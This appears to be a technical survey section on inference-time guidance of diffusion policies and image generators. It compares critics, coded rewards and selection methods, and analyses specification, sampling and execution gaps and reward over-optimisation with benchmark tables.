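Success rose from 48.0% to 53.3% on average across eight simulated tasks and two versions of the policy. It improved in 14 of the 16 comparisons, although Wang and colleagues report results for the best settings they found in a search. The same classifier also helped versions of the policy that had trained for about three times as long, raising success by an average of 7.5 percentage points on each of two tasks. It therefore carries over to an updated policy, but none of these tests applied it to a new task.

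Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026) found in *ReGuide* that guidance is more useful for generating training data than for controlling the robot directly. They divide the demonstrations into phases, store typical states for each phase, and use a dynamics model to steer the robot back toward the states of the current phase. They apply guidance only when the predicted state is moderately far from the typical ones, because the robot needs no correction when it is closer and the dynamics model is unreliable when it is further away. On one task, guidance added 4.4 points with the upper limit on distance and 1.4 points without it.

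Lin and colleagues then train the policy on only the successful attempts. The table shows success rates as percentages. The two middle columns of retrained policies use equal numbers of attempts.

| Task | Base policy | Guidance only | Retrained, unguided attempts | Retrained, guided attempts | Best after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2 | 50.1 | 57.6 | 67.6 | 72.3 |
| Square | 56.3 | 58.4 | 64.9 | 71.4 | 73.4 |
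| Transport | 46.6 | 51.4 | 59.2 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| Tool Hang | 3.1 | 3.8 | – | 16.6 | 24.0 |

Guidance alone added 1 to 5 points. Retraining on unguided attempts added 8 to 13, and using guided attempts instead added another 7 to 10. Lin and colleagues attribute this to guided successes including recoveries from mistakes, which the original demonstrations lack. They chose the number of attempts based on the final score, so the exact figures are probably too high. The method also changes the policy's weights, so it isn't purely steering, and it still needs occasional successes to learn from.

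A critic can also steer a policy without a gradient. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) introduced V-GPS, in which the policy proposes several actions, a critic ranks them, and the robot carries out one that ranks highly. The critic takes the written instruction as an input and was trained on about 175,000 demonstrations from two kinds of robot. On six real tasks, it raised average success from 24% to 44%. The same critic also improved five policies in simulation, though three of them by only 1 to 3 percentage points. *Guided Action Flow* (2026) instead uses a critic's gradient to guide sampling from a frozen policy. That critic's inputs are the arm's position, visual features and a candidate action. Unless the visual features reflect the instruction, a new instruction in the same scene would not change the critic's scores.

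The learned methods differ most in what they need when the goal changes:

| Method | What it learns | What a new goal requires |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuide | how the scene will look after an action | pictures of the outcome (Du and Song used 20), and new recordings if the object is unfamiliar |
| PPGuide | which actions go with success or failure | new attempts, including some successes, then a new classifier and new tuning |
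| ReGuide | outcomes of actions, and typical states in each phase | new demonstrations and attempts, a new dynamics model, new phases and thresholds, then retraining |
| V-GPS | future reward for an action under an instruction | nothing if the words and objects are familiar, otherwise more data |

### Reward code for each stage

VLS requires no training for a new task. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, writes the guidance function for the scene in front of the robot. *VLS* describes the procedure:

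1. The vision-language model picks out the objects that matter for the instruction. Segment Anything, a pretrained vision model, finds their outlines, and a depth camera gives the position of each visible point in three dimensions. The program groups these points by position and by their DINOv2 features, and keeps a few representative keypoints.
2. The vision-language model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a mug and then carrying it to a plate. For each stage it writes a differentiable reward in Python that scores a proposed movement against the keypoints, for example by distance.
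3. The policy starts a batch of proposals from random noise. Early in sampling, an extra term pushes the proposals apart so that they don't all settle on the same approach.
4. At each denoising step, the program adds the reward's gradient to every proposal. It then resamples the batch, copying proposals with high rewards and dropping those with low ones.
5. The robot carries out one of the finished proposals, and the program decides whether to continue with the current stage.

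Two thresholds control the last decision. A reward above the upper one suggests that the stage is complete, and a reward below the lower one suggests that the robot needs more guidance or another try. Between them nothing changes, which keeps the program from rapidly switching back and forth between stages. When the reward crosses a threshold, the vision-language model examines what happened and selects the next reward function. This feedback, which GPT-4 did not have in CTG++, is important because the reward scores the planned movement, and a well-planned grasp can still slip.

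The published algorithm's resampling rule could cause trouble because differences in reward compound over rounds. The chance that a proposal survives resampling is proportional to exp(R), where R is its reward, so a proposal that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as likely to survive one round but about 22,000 times as likely to survive ten. Exact sampling toward the tilted distribution avoids this build-up by dividing out the previous step's value each time.

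The other detail is the guidance strength, which the program sets after each movement to

λ_max · sigmoid(1 − R_now/R_first)

where R_first is the reward of the stage's first planned movement. If rewards are positive, doubling the reward lowers the strength from 50% to 27% of its maximum, so the base policy takes over as the stage nears completion. But a vision-language model might naturally use minus the distance to the mug as the reward. As that reward improves from −0.4 to −0.1, the strength rises from 50% to 68%, the opposite of what the formula is for.

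### What VLS gained

In CALVIN, VLS moved the requested cube in 94% of trials and operated the requested part in 87%, compared with about 13% and 9% for the base policy. The paper reports a lead over earlier steering methods of up to 31 points in its abstract and introduction, but 15 to 25 points in a figure caption. The base policy already produces all of these behaviours some of the time, so the test measures how well the robot follows instructions.

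LIBERO-PRO, a harder simulated benchmark, tests new instructions and new arrangements separately. The base policy is a fine-tuned version of π0.5, and each entry is a success rate in per cent over 200 attempts:

| Group of tasks | New instruction, base → VLS | New arrangement, base → VLS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 12.0 → 33.5 | 29.0 → 38.0 |
| Spatial | 48.5 → 54.0 | 41.0 → 42.0 |
| Long | 21.5 → 25.5 | 11.0 → 15.5 |
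| Object | 10.5 → 41.0 | 16.0 → 45.0 |
| average | 23.1 → 38.5 | 24.3 → 35.1 |

The overall gain is 13 points. More than half of it comes from the Object group, where tasks differ mainly in which object the robot picks up and keypoints should help most. The gains on Long and Spatial tasks are small enough that chance could explain any one of them. Even with VLS, almost two thirds of all attempts failed. Two other policies, OpenVLA and π0, scored zero on every group without steering. The table has no results for steering them, so it doesn't show whether guidance can help a policy that never succeeds without it.

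The ablations show that the gradient matters most. Without it, success in CALVIN fell almost to zero, even though resampling still favoured high-scoring proposals. Removing the resampling or the push between proposals lowered success less but made episodes longer. Du and Song had a similar result when they used their dynamics model only to choose among five samples. The robot did no better on the cubes than the unsteered policy, because selection can't help when none of the samples heads for the right object.

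VLS also ran on a real Franka arm with π0.5, where grasping the correct object earned half credit and completing the task earned full credit. On familiar tasks it averaged 69%, against 50% without guidance. When a mug the policy had never encountered replaced a banana, VLS scored 40% and the unguided policy scored 0%. Over 20 trials, a score of 40% could mean 8 completed tasks or 16 correct grasps with no completed task. Larger batches of proposals improve success but slow the robot down, and the VLS paper gives this delay as the main limitation.

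### Did DynaGuide have the same information?

The comparison with DynaGuide gave the two methods different information. In Du and Song's design, DynaGuide receives images from other episodes, where the cubes are in different places, but no instruction or coordinates. VLS has the instruction, a depth camera and the cube's current position. Because the cube starts somewhere new each time, its current position is most of the information the task requires.

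The other competing method, ITPS, steers the arm toward a fixed point in space. Du and Song set that point to the average final position in 20 recordings, which works for a drawer but not for a cube that moves between episodes. The VLS paper also reports that ITPS fails on the cubes.

DynaGuide also had an advantage, because its dynamics model was trained on recordings from CALVIN. VLS used no CALVIN recordings, although it relies on much larger pretrained models. A fairer test of the reward code would give ITPS the keypoint that VLS finds. If steering toward that point worked nearly as well as VLS, most of the gain would come from locating the object rather than from the code.

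### The objection to critics

VLS also objects to critics in principle. It argues that a critic adds a learned objective, which can pull the policy toward actions the critic scores highly. It holds that the base policy should stay as it is, and that only the current task's constraints should change what the robot does.

A defender of critics can reply that reward code, like a critic, leaves the policy's weights frozen and pushes its samples toward whatever scores well. A coded reward for closeness to the mug favours the direct route, even if a glass stands in the way. How far the samples move depends on the function and the guidance strength, not on whether the function was learned. V-GPS uses its critic only to rank actions that the policy proposed, so it stays closer to the base policy than gradient guidance does.

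The objection is more convincing when the goal changes. A critic trained on putting a mushroom on a cloth may still give high scores to actions that move it towards the cloth when the user asks for the pot. Nakamoto and colleagues' critic takes the instruction as an input, but they acknowledge that it is limited when the wording and objects are completely new. Code written for the new request carries over nothing from the old one.

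On familiar tasks, the evidence favors the critic. V-GPS raised success at putting a mushroom on a cloth from 35% to 70%, largely by keeping the gripper closed until the mushroom was over the cloth. With a slippery plastic pepper, success rose from 15% to 35%. The critic had learned from demonstrations when to grip and let go. Distance to a keypoint doesn't provide this timing, so someone writing a rule for it would have to work it out in advance.

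### Written goals with more than one peak

A correct written goal can still mislead the gradient if it has several peaks. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, built such a case for a simulated arm that moves four blocks. The base model had trained on ordinary block stacking. The new reward has a broad peak at a poor location and a narrow, higher peak at a good one. With their weights and proportions, and the locations placed along a line, the reward for putting a block at x is

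J(x) = −|x| + 1.5|x − 3| − 2|x − 4|

It equals −3.5 at the poor location (x = 0), falls to −5 at x = 3 and rises to −2.5 at the good location (x = 4). From any x below 3, the gradient leads to the poor location, and more guidance only moves the block there faster.

The planner searches in two stages. It first generates a set of complete plans, pushing them apart in features the reward doesn't depend on, such as joint angles. It then keeps each plan up to a random point, adds a little noise to the rest and denoises it again using the reward's gradient. Finally, it scores all the plans and keeps the best. The second stage starts from almost finished plans, where the gradient of a written rule is most accurate.

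A block earns one point at the good location and half a point at the poor one. Drawing several plans and keeping the best earned 35.7% of the available points, while the two-stage planner earned 66.8%. Putting every block in the poor location would earn 50%, so the two-stage planner must have put at least a third of the blocks in the good one. Removing the planner's second stage lowered its score to 35.5%, while removing the push for variety lowered it only to 66.6%. These results don't support Jeon and colleagues' view that the push for variety was responsible for the improvement.

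On two block tasks with a single target for each block, the planner beat sample-and-select by only 1.3 and 5.6 points. Its advantage was larger in a maze where the path had to pass a piece of gold on the way to the exit. On mazes with a fixed exit, it averaged 43.7, compared with 21.1 for sample-and-select. Success depends on how close the path comes to the gold at its nearest point. Jeon and colleagues used that distance to choose among finished plans, but they steered with the gradient of the summed distance from every point on the path, which pulls the whole path toward the gold.

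## Whether a better guidance score means the intended outcome

In the gold-picking maze, Jeon and colleagues followed the gradient of one formula and chose among finished plans with another, while the task itself was to reach the gold before the exit. A high score can fail to bring about the intended outcome at three separate points:

- The specification gap lies between what the user wants and what the score measures on a finished sample.
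- The sampling gap lies between the score that the sampler follows at a noisy state and the score of the sample it ends up with.
- The execution gap lies between the planned result and what happens in closed loop, when a controller carries out the plan and other people respond. Pictures have no execution gap.

On mazes with a fixed exit, a single plan steered by the summed distance to the gold scored 6.8. Drawing several plans and keeping the one that came nearest to the gold scored 21.1, partly because there were more plans to choose from and partly because nearest distance was the right formula for choosing among them.

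### Two metres clear of everything

Suppose an engineer writes a rule to keep a car at least two metres from other vehicles. The loss sums max(0, 2 − d)² over all nearby vehicles and all time steps of a four-second plan, where d is the gap in metres between the car and the other vehicle, measured between their sides or ends. The car is in the middle lane of a motorway, catching up with two lorries, one in each neighbouring lane. The lanes are 3.5 metres wide and the lorries 2.5 metres wide, which leaves 4.5 metres between the lorries. The car is 1.8 metres wide, so it would pass with 1.35 metres on each side, and each lorry would add 0.42 to the loss for every time step the car is alongside.

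The formula gives a perfect score, zero loss, both to staying behind the lorries at their speed and to stopping in the middle of the motorway. A car approaching from 150 metres behind at 30 m/s covers only 120 metres before the plan ends, so the loss doesn't include the crash that may follow. The choice between the two plans therefore depends on the base model and on how strongly the gradient pushes the plan towards braking.

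A value function trained on motorway recordings could replace the rule. In this example, it predicts the total reward over 100 minutes of driving, where each near miss counts as −1. The recorded cars averaged −2 at 30 m/s and −1 at 20 m/s, and none stopped. A network that extends this trend in a straight line predicts 0 at 10 m/s and +1 at a standstill, although the highest possible total is 0. Its gradient points towards lower speeds all the way down to zero.

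The rule has no term for blocking the road, and the recordings have no example of it.

### "A written rule can be read, so it can be trusted"

A reader can easily confirm that the two-metre rule measures gaps, counts every vehicle and scores smaller gaps as worse. Its fault is a missing term, which is harder to notice than an error in a written one. People don't reliably find even written errors, as the reversed collision rule in CTG++ showed.

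A sensible rule can also be unsuitable for the data. Yu, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization-Enhanced Multi-Guided Diffusion Model for Traffic Scenario Generation*, found that 13.9% of the road users in their nuScenes training data had already collided with something, according to their recorded paths. Most of those they illustrate were parked vehicles standing slightly off the mapped road. A loss for leaving the road counts such a vehicle as being in a collision, so the traffic models accelerated parked cars to get them out of it. Yu, Kim and colleagues could discover this only by examining the recordings, and they then excluded these vehicles from both the loss and the evaluation.

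The engineer learns even less about the sampling gap from reading the rule, because the gradient depends on the base model as well as on the formula. Early in sampling, the clean estimate may end alongside the lorries, which lowers the score, even if every plan that could still emerge ends well behind or well ahead of them. On the execution gap, the engineer can see that the rule uses forecasts of the lorries' positions, but not whether the forecasts are right.

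Two kinds of test reveal more than reading the function does. One is a unit test, which runs the function on plans whose correct ranking is known. The two-metre rule passes a test that compares a gap of one metre with a gap of three. It fails a test that requires stopping to score worse than following the lorries, because it gives both a penalty of zero. But the engineer will write that test only after realising that the car might stop.

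Logical satisfaction is a stronger result, but it covers less. If the engineer writes the rule in signal temporal logic and the finished plan has positive robustness, the plan provably meets the formula at every time step checked. This closes the sampling gap for that plan, regardless of how the gradient behaved during sampling. It does not narrow the specification gap, because the stopped car also meets the formula. The proof also covers only the planned positions, so a driver behind who brakes late can still prevent the intended outcome even though the proof holds.

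The argument is therefore too strong, but readable rules are easier to correct once a fault is found. The engineer can add a penalty for driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic, rerun the old tests and know exactly what has changed. To correct the value function, the engineer needs recordings of stopped cars on motorways, or a simulator that produces realistic ones, and must then retrain the function, which may change its predictions in all other situations.

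### "A value is trained on outcomes, so it aims at outcomes"

This argument is strongest for the execution gap. If a critic learns from driving that actually took place, its training targets reflect tyre slip and other drivers' reactions, which a formula applied to planned positions leaves out. The critic can learn that a certain kind of merge tends to end badly even if nobody knows why. However, those outcomes came from one driving program among one population of drivers, and they may not hold for the program the critic now steers.

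A better guidance score may not mean the intended outcome, for two reasons. First, someone had to decide what counts as a good outcome, and a score based on near misses leaves out the delay and danger that a stopped car causes others. Second, even with a perfect definition, training makes predictions accurate only on average over the recorded situations. Guidance steers toward the situations with the highest predictions, and some of those are high because the network is wrong.

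The size of this effect can be calculated for selection. Suppose 50 plans are equally good, and the value function's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. The plan with the highest prediction will appear about 11 points better than it is. If the plans' true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 5, the winner's prediction will be about 16 points above average and its true quality about 8 points above average. Selection still helps, but half of the apparent gain is error. The calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. In the motorway example they are related, because the largest error is at the worst speed.

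Engineers have three common checks for a learned value:

- Held-out calibration compares predictions with outcomes in recordings that the network didn't train on. If the network predicts a 5% risk for a group of situations, about 5% should end in a near miss. Passing establishes that the predictions hold for situations like the recorded ones. The held-out motorway recordings contain no stopped cars either, so the faulty value function can pass perfectly.
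- An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task. Where they disagree, the data probably didn't settle the answer, and the program can subtract a penalty for disagreement from the score. But five networks that all continue the same straight line will agree on +1 for a standstill, so agreement doesn't establish that they are right.
- Closed-loop trials measure how often the intended outcome occurs with a particular controller and particular traffic. They are the only one of the three that tests the execution gap, and they can expose the other two as well.

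Closed-loop trials need a measure of the outcome that is separate from the guidance score, since a trial that counts only gaps under two metres might pass the stopped car. The result also depends on the simulated traffic. Cars that replay recordings will drive into a stopped car, while simulated drivers who always brake in time will make stopping look safe. Rare failures take many runs to detect. If none of 300 independent runs ends in a crash, the true crash rate could still be close to 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

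A value function trained on noisy samples can also narrow the sampling gap, but an ordinary critic evaluated at the clean estimate has the same difficulty with that gap as a written rule.

### High scores on worse pictures

In image generation, people can look at the result and compare it with the score. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, studied direct noise optimisation, which is related to the guidance described so far. The base model stays frozen. In each of 50 rounds, the program runs the sampler to the end, computes the reward's gradient with respect to the random input noise, and changes the noise. The program scores only finished pictures, so there is no sampling gap, and anything that goes wrong is a fault of the score.

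The main reward was an aesthetic score from a network that rates how attractive a picture is without access to the prompt. When the prompt asked for a fly, noise optimisation produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. Other pictures came out oversaturated, with unnatural textures. When the reward was darkness, the optimisation turned pictures almost completely black and removed a white cat that the prompt had asked for. When the reward was small file size, it produced a nearly blank image.

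The table gives average results for 45 animal prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches its prompt. The last column gives the results of GPT-4o's comparison of each method's picture with the base model's.

| Method | Aesthetic score (the target) | CLIPScore | Preferred to the base model | Minutes per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| base model | 5.37 | – | – | 0.04 |
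| best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 25 of 45 | 1.64 |
| direct noise optimisation | 9.04 | 22.96 | 19 of 45 | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 27 of 45 | 5 |

Noise optimisation had by far the highest score on the target and the lowest on the independent measure. GPT-4o's verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, since a difference of a few prompts could be chance, and GPT-4o was instructed to mark down vivid colours and extreme sharpening, both faults that noise optimisation produces. The human study is more convincing because its hundred volunteers compared the pictures without those instructions. MIRA won 80.3% of the comparisons with noise optimisation. On the larger SDXL model, with a human-preference reward that does take the prompt into account, MIRA won only 55.75%.

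### Why ordinary-looking noise is no protection

Noise optimisation already included a penalty, as a safeguard, that keeps the altered noise statistically similar to fresh random noise. Zhai and colleagues argue that no restriction on the noise can be enough, because two nearly identical noise samples can lead to very different pictures.

Their proof uses a simplified sampler in which each of T steps multiplies the state by θ and adds fresh noise of variance σ². For two starting noises a distance δ apart, the KL divergence between the resulting distributions of finished samples is

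θ^(2T)(θ² − 1) / (2σ²(θ^(2T) − 1)) · δ²

A large enough θ makes the divergence arbitrarily large, however small δ is. The proof shows that closeness is not guaranteed, but it doesn't show that real image generators behave this way. With θ = 1.1, σ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the divergence after 100 steps is only about 0.00001, because the sampler stretches the fresh noise along with the difference. The paper's example pictures are better evidence, since they show that tiny changes to the noise of a real model produce visibly different images.

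The number of dimensions is another reason. Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts a standard picture from 16,384 random numbers. Suppose the program changes each by 0.08, up or down as the gradient indicates. No single number looks unusual, and the length of the whole vector grows by only about 0.3%, but the changes add up to a shift of about 10 in the direction that the reward favours. The base model's noise has a standard deviation of 1 along any one direction chosen in advance, so random sampling would almost never move that far. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) similarly argues that steering in pixel space or in the generator's compressed image space can satisfy the reward with meaningless noise patterns, because both spaces have so many unstructured dimensions.

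MIRA therefore penalises changes in the pictures instead. Nobody can compute the exact penalty, the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of pictures, so MIRA uses a substitute. This substitute sums σ_t²‖score‖² along the sampling path for the original noise and for the altered noise, and takes the difference. Unlike a KL divergence, this difference can be negative, so a value near zero doesn't prove that the pictures have stayed close. Zhai and colleagues show that it stays near zero under MIRA, but this is expected because MIRA penalises it. Their stronger evidence is a separate measure of distance from the base model's pictures, which was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for noise optimisation.

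Much of MIRA's protection against score gains that miss the intended outcome comes from raising the score less. MIRA raised the aesthetic score by 0.28, while noise optimisation raised it by 3.68. Generating 50 images and keeping the highest-scoring one raised it by 0.74 in a third of the time.

### Gains that other scorers confirm

A high score doesn't have to come at this price. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, combine gradient guidance with repeated selection in a method called DAS:

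1. The program denoises several samples of the same prompt in parallel, usually 16.
2. At each step, it moves every sample along the reward's gradient at the clean estimate.
3. It gives each sample a weight, which rises with the improvement in predicted reward and falls if the base model would have been unlikely to take that step.
4. When the weights become uneven, it copies samples with large weights and drops those with small ones.
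5. It multiplies the reward by a factor that starts at zero and grows to one, a technique called tempering.

With enough samples, the weights correct the gradient's errors, and the results follow the tilted distribution. Tempering makes better use of a small number of samples. It multiplies the reward by 1.008^k − 1 after k steps, which is 0.08 after 10 steps, 0.49 after 50 and 1 after about 90. The reward therefore has little influence at the start, when the clean estimate is least accurate.

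In this test, DAS steered towards higher scores from PickScore, a network that predicts which picture people prefer for a given prompt. It did not use HPSv2 or ImageReward, which are also preference networks. The diversity measure is the average perceptual difference between pictures.

| Measure | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | with DAS | SDXL | with DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (the target) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
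| HPSv2 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| Diversity | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.608 |

All three preference scores rose on both models, while diversity barely fell on one model and rose on the other. If DAS had only exploited a fault in PickScore, the other two scores would probably not have risen. But the three scoring networks are not fully independent and may share some faults, because all three were trained on human choices between pictures, and PickScore and HPSv2 use the same type of underlying vision network.

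When Kim and colleagues steered towards the aesthetic score without tempering, ImageReward was low even with 32 samples. With tempering, 4 to 8 samples were enough to raise both scores. Zhai and colleagues compared DAS with MIRA at equal computing time. When both methods steered towards the aesthetic score, GPT-4o preferred DAS for 28 of 45 prompts. MIRA won clearly when the reward was brightness or darkness, and it needed less than half as much memory as DAS.

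*Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) reports another favourable case, in which guidance improved every measure over the same generator without it, at every computing budget tested. Reward hacking at sampling time therefore depends on the choice of reward and how strongly the program applies it. Plain guidance can still go wrong. In one case it erased the welder to brighten a circle, though reward damping reduced this error.

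Retraining a model on a reward can fail in similar ways, but such results don't measure steering, because retraining changes the weights used for every later picture. With only 1,024 reward evaluations allowed, one retraining method reached an aesthetic score of 6.88 and an ImageReward of −0.31. DAS, which kept the generator frozen and used a learned stand-in for the reward as guidance, reached 6.77 and 1.25. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a model retrained to include requested objects began to omit or simplify backgrounds, and that adding a human-preference reward restored them.

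### Selecting plans or following the value gradient

For planners, a fair test of a learned value is the reward the robot earns when it acts. Lu and colleagues ran this test on several ways of using a value, all with the same planner. One way follows the value's gradient during sampling. Another, which their own planner uses, has a critic select among up to 50 unguided plans. The table also includes plans drawn at random, without using a value. For the first three groups of tasks, it shows each method's results at its best setting for how many moments a plan skips between steps.

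| Tasks | No guidance | Value gradient | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 163.6 |
| Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 83.8 |
| Adroit (a robotic hand) | 60.9 | 62.0 | 69.5 |

Selection did best in every group. The value gradient helped a great deal only in Maze2D, the simplest of the four, and did slightly worse than no guidance in the kitchen group. Selection had the advantage of more computation, since it generates many more plans for each decision. But Lu and colleagues tuned the gradient's strength separately for each task, and selection has no such setting.

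Part of the explanation is that selection has no sampling gap, because the critic scores only complete plans, the kind it was trained on. Lu and colleagues also hypothesize that selection needs recordings with many near-optimal examples, so that the base model often produces good plans. In the kitchen tasks, where most recordings were mediocre, classifier-free guidance towards a high return scored 88.6 and beat selection.

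Their detailed results also include a case in which choosing the best-scoring plan lowered performance. When AntMaze plans recorded every fifth moment, selection averaged 29.6, while random plans averaged 41.4 and the value gradient 41.5. On one of the large mazes, selection scored 2.6 and random plans 16.8. The same base model generated both the selected and the random plans, so the critic must have given its highest scores to plans that were worse than average or harder to carry out. Recording every 25th moment reversed the result. The critic's scores would not have revealed the difference without runs in the simulator.

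A plan can also fail because the movements in it are impossible. *Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (2024) attributes many failures of early diffusion planners to acting on a single sampled plan, which may be unreliable. Its method merges many plans into a tree and acts on the branch with the most support. In Jeon and colleagues' mazes, this raised the score from 6.8 to 10.8. Choosing the best-supported branch removes outliers but doesn't help when the base model makes the same mistake in most of the plans.

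### What the remedies cost

Four remedies recur in this work, and each leaves something open:

| Remedy | Main cost | Specification gap | Sampling gap | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker guidance | less of the desired effect | fewer chances to exploit a fault | smaller errors | little change |
| Selection among n finished samples | n times the sampling | exploitation limited by n | closed | open, unless each plan is simulated |
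| Several scores together | more computation, and weights to choose | narrower if the scores have different faults | open | open |
| Written constraint beside a learned value | an author and the scene data it needs | closed for the case it names | closed if applied to finished plans | only as good as the forecasts |

The easiest remedy is to weaken the guidance so that the base model has more influence on the result. This helps with the stopped car in particular. Because the recordings contain no stopped cars, the value function scores them wrongly, but the base model is also very unlikely to generate one unless the gradient is strong enough to override it. In MIRA, a heavier penalty for changing the pictures similarly lowered the reward and improved the match with the prompt.

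Selecting one of n independent samples can make any kind of sample at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. If the base model stops on the motorway in one plan in a million, choosing among 50 plans leads to a stop at most 50 times in a million, however highly the value function scores it. Gradient guidance has no such limit. The limit also makes selection unlikely to find a desired plan that is equally rare.

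Adding scores works only if they don't counteract one another. Yu, Kim and colleagues applied two written rules, separately and together, to CTG and to their own traffic model, and measured the percentages of vehicles that left the road or collided. Without guidance, 4.96% of vehicles collided in CTG and 7.97% in their model.

| Rule | CTG: off the road | CTG: collisions | Their model: off the road | Their model: collisions |
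|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid collisions | 8.92 | 0.79 | 11.19 | 2.48 |
| stay on the road | 1.84 | 9.68 | 2.81 | 8.26 |
| both | 1.84 | 4.65 | 3.39 | 2.76 |

In CTG, the rule for staying on the road nearly doubled collisions when used alone, and it cancelled almost all the benefit of the collision rule when the two were combined. In the other model, the two rules together did nearly as well on each measure as the matching rule did alone. Whether two rules can coexist depends on the base model as well as their formulas, because the model has to offer movements that satisfy both. The weights also matter. When Kim and colleagues combined the aesthetic score with CLIPScore, the dog requested in the prompt appeared consistently only once the aesthetic score had less than 90% of the weight.

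A written constraint suits a known fault. In the motorway example, the engineer could keep the learned value and add a rule against driving more than 10 m/s slower than nearby traffic when the lane ahead is clear. G2DP similarly uses a written route term alongside its learned cost grid.

If the program adds the constraint to the guidance score as another term, a large enough benefit predicted by the value function can outweigh it. Using the constraint to filter finished plans avoids this problem, but the program then needs a fallback for when no plan passes. Many robots stop in that situation, but on the motorway the filter is meant to prevent stopping.
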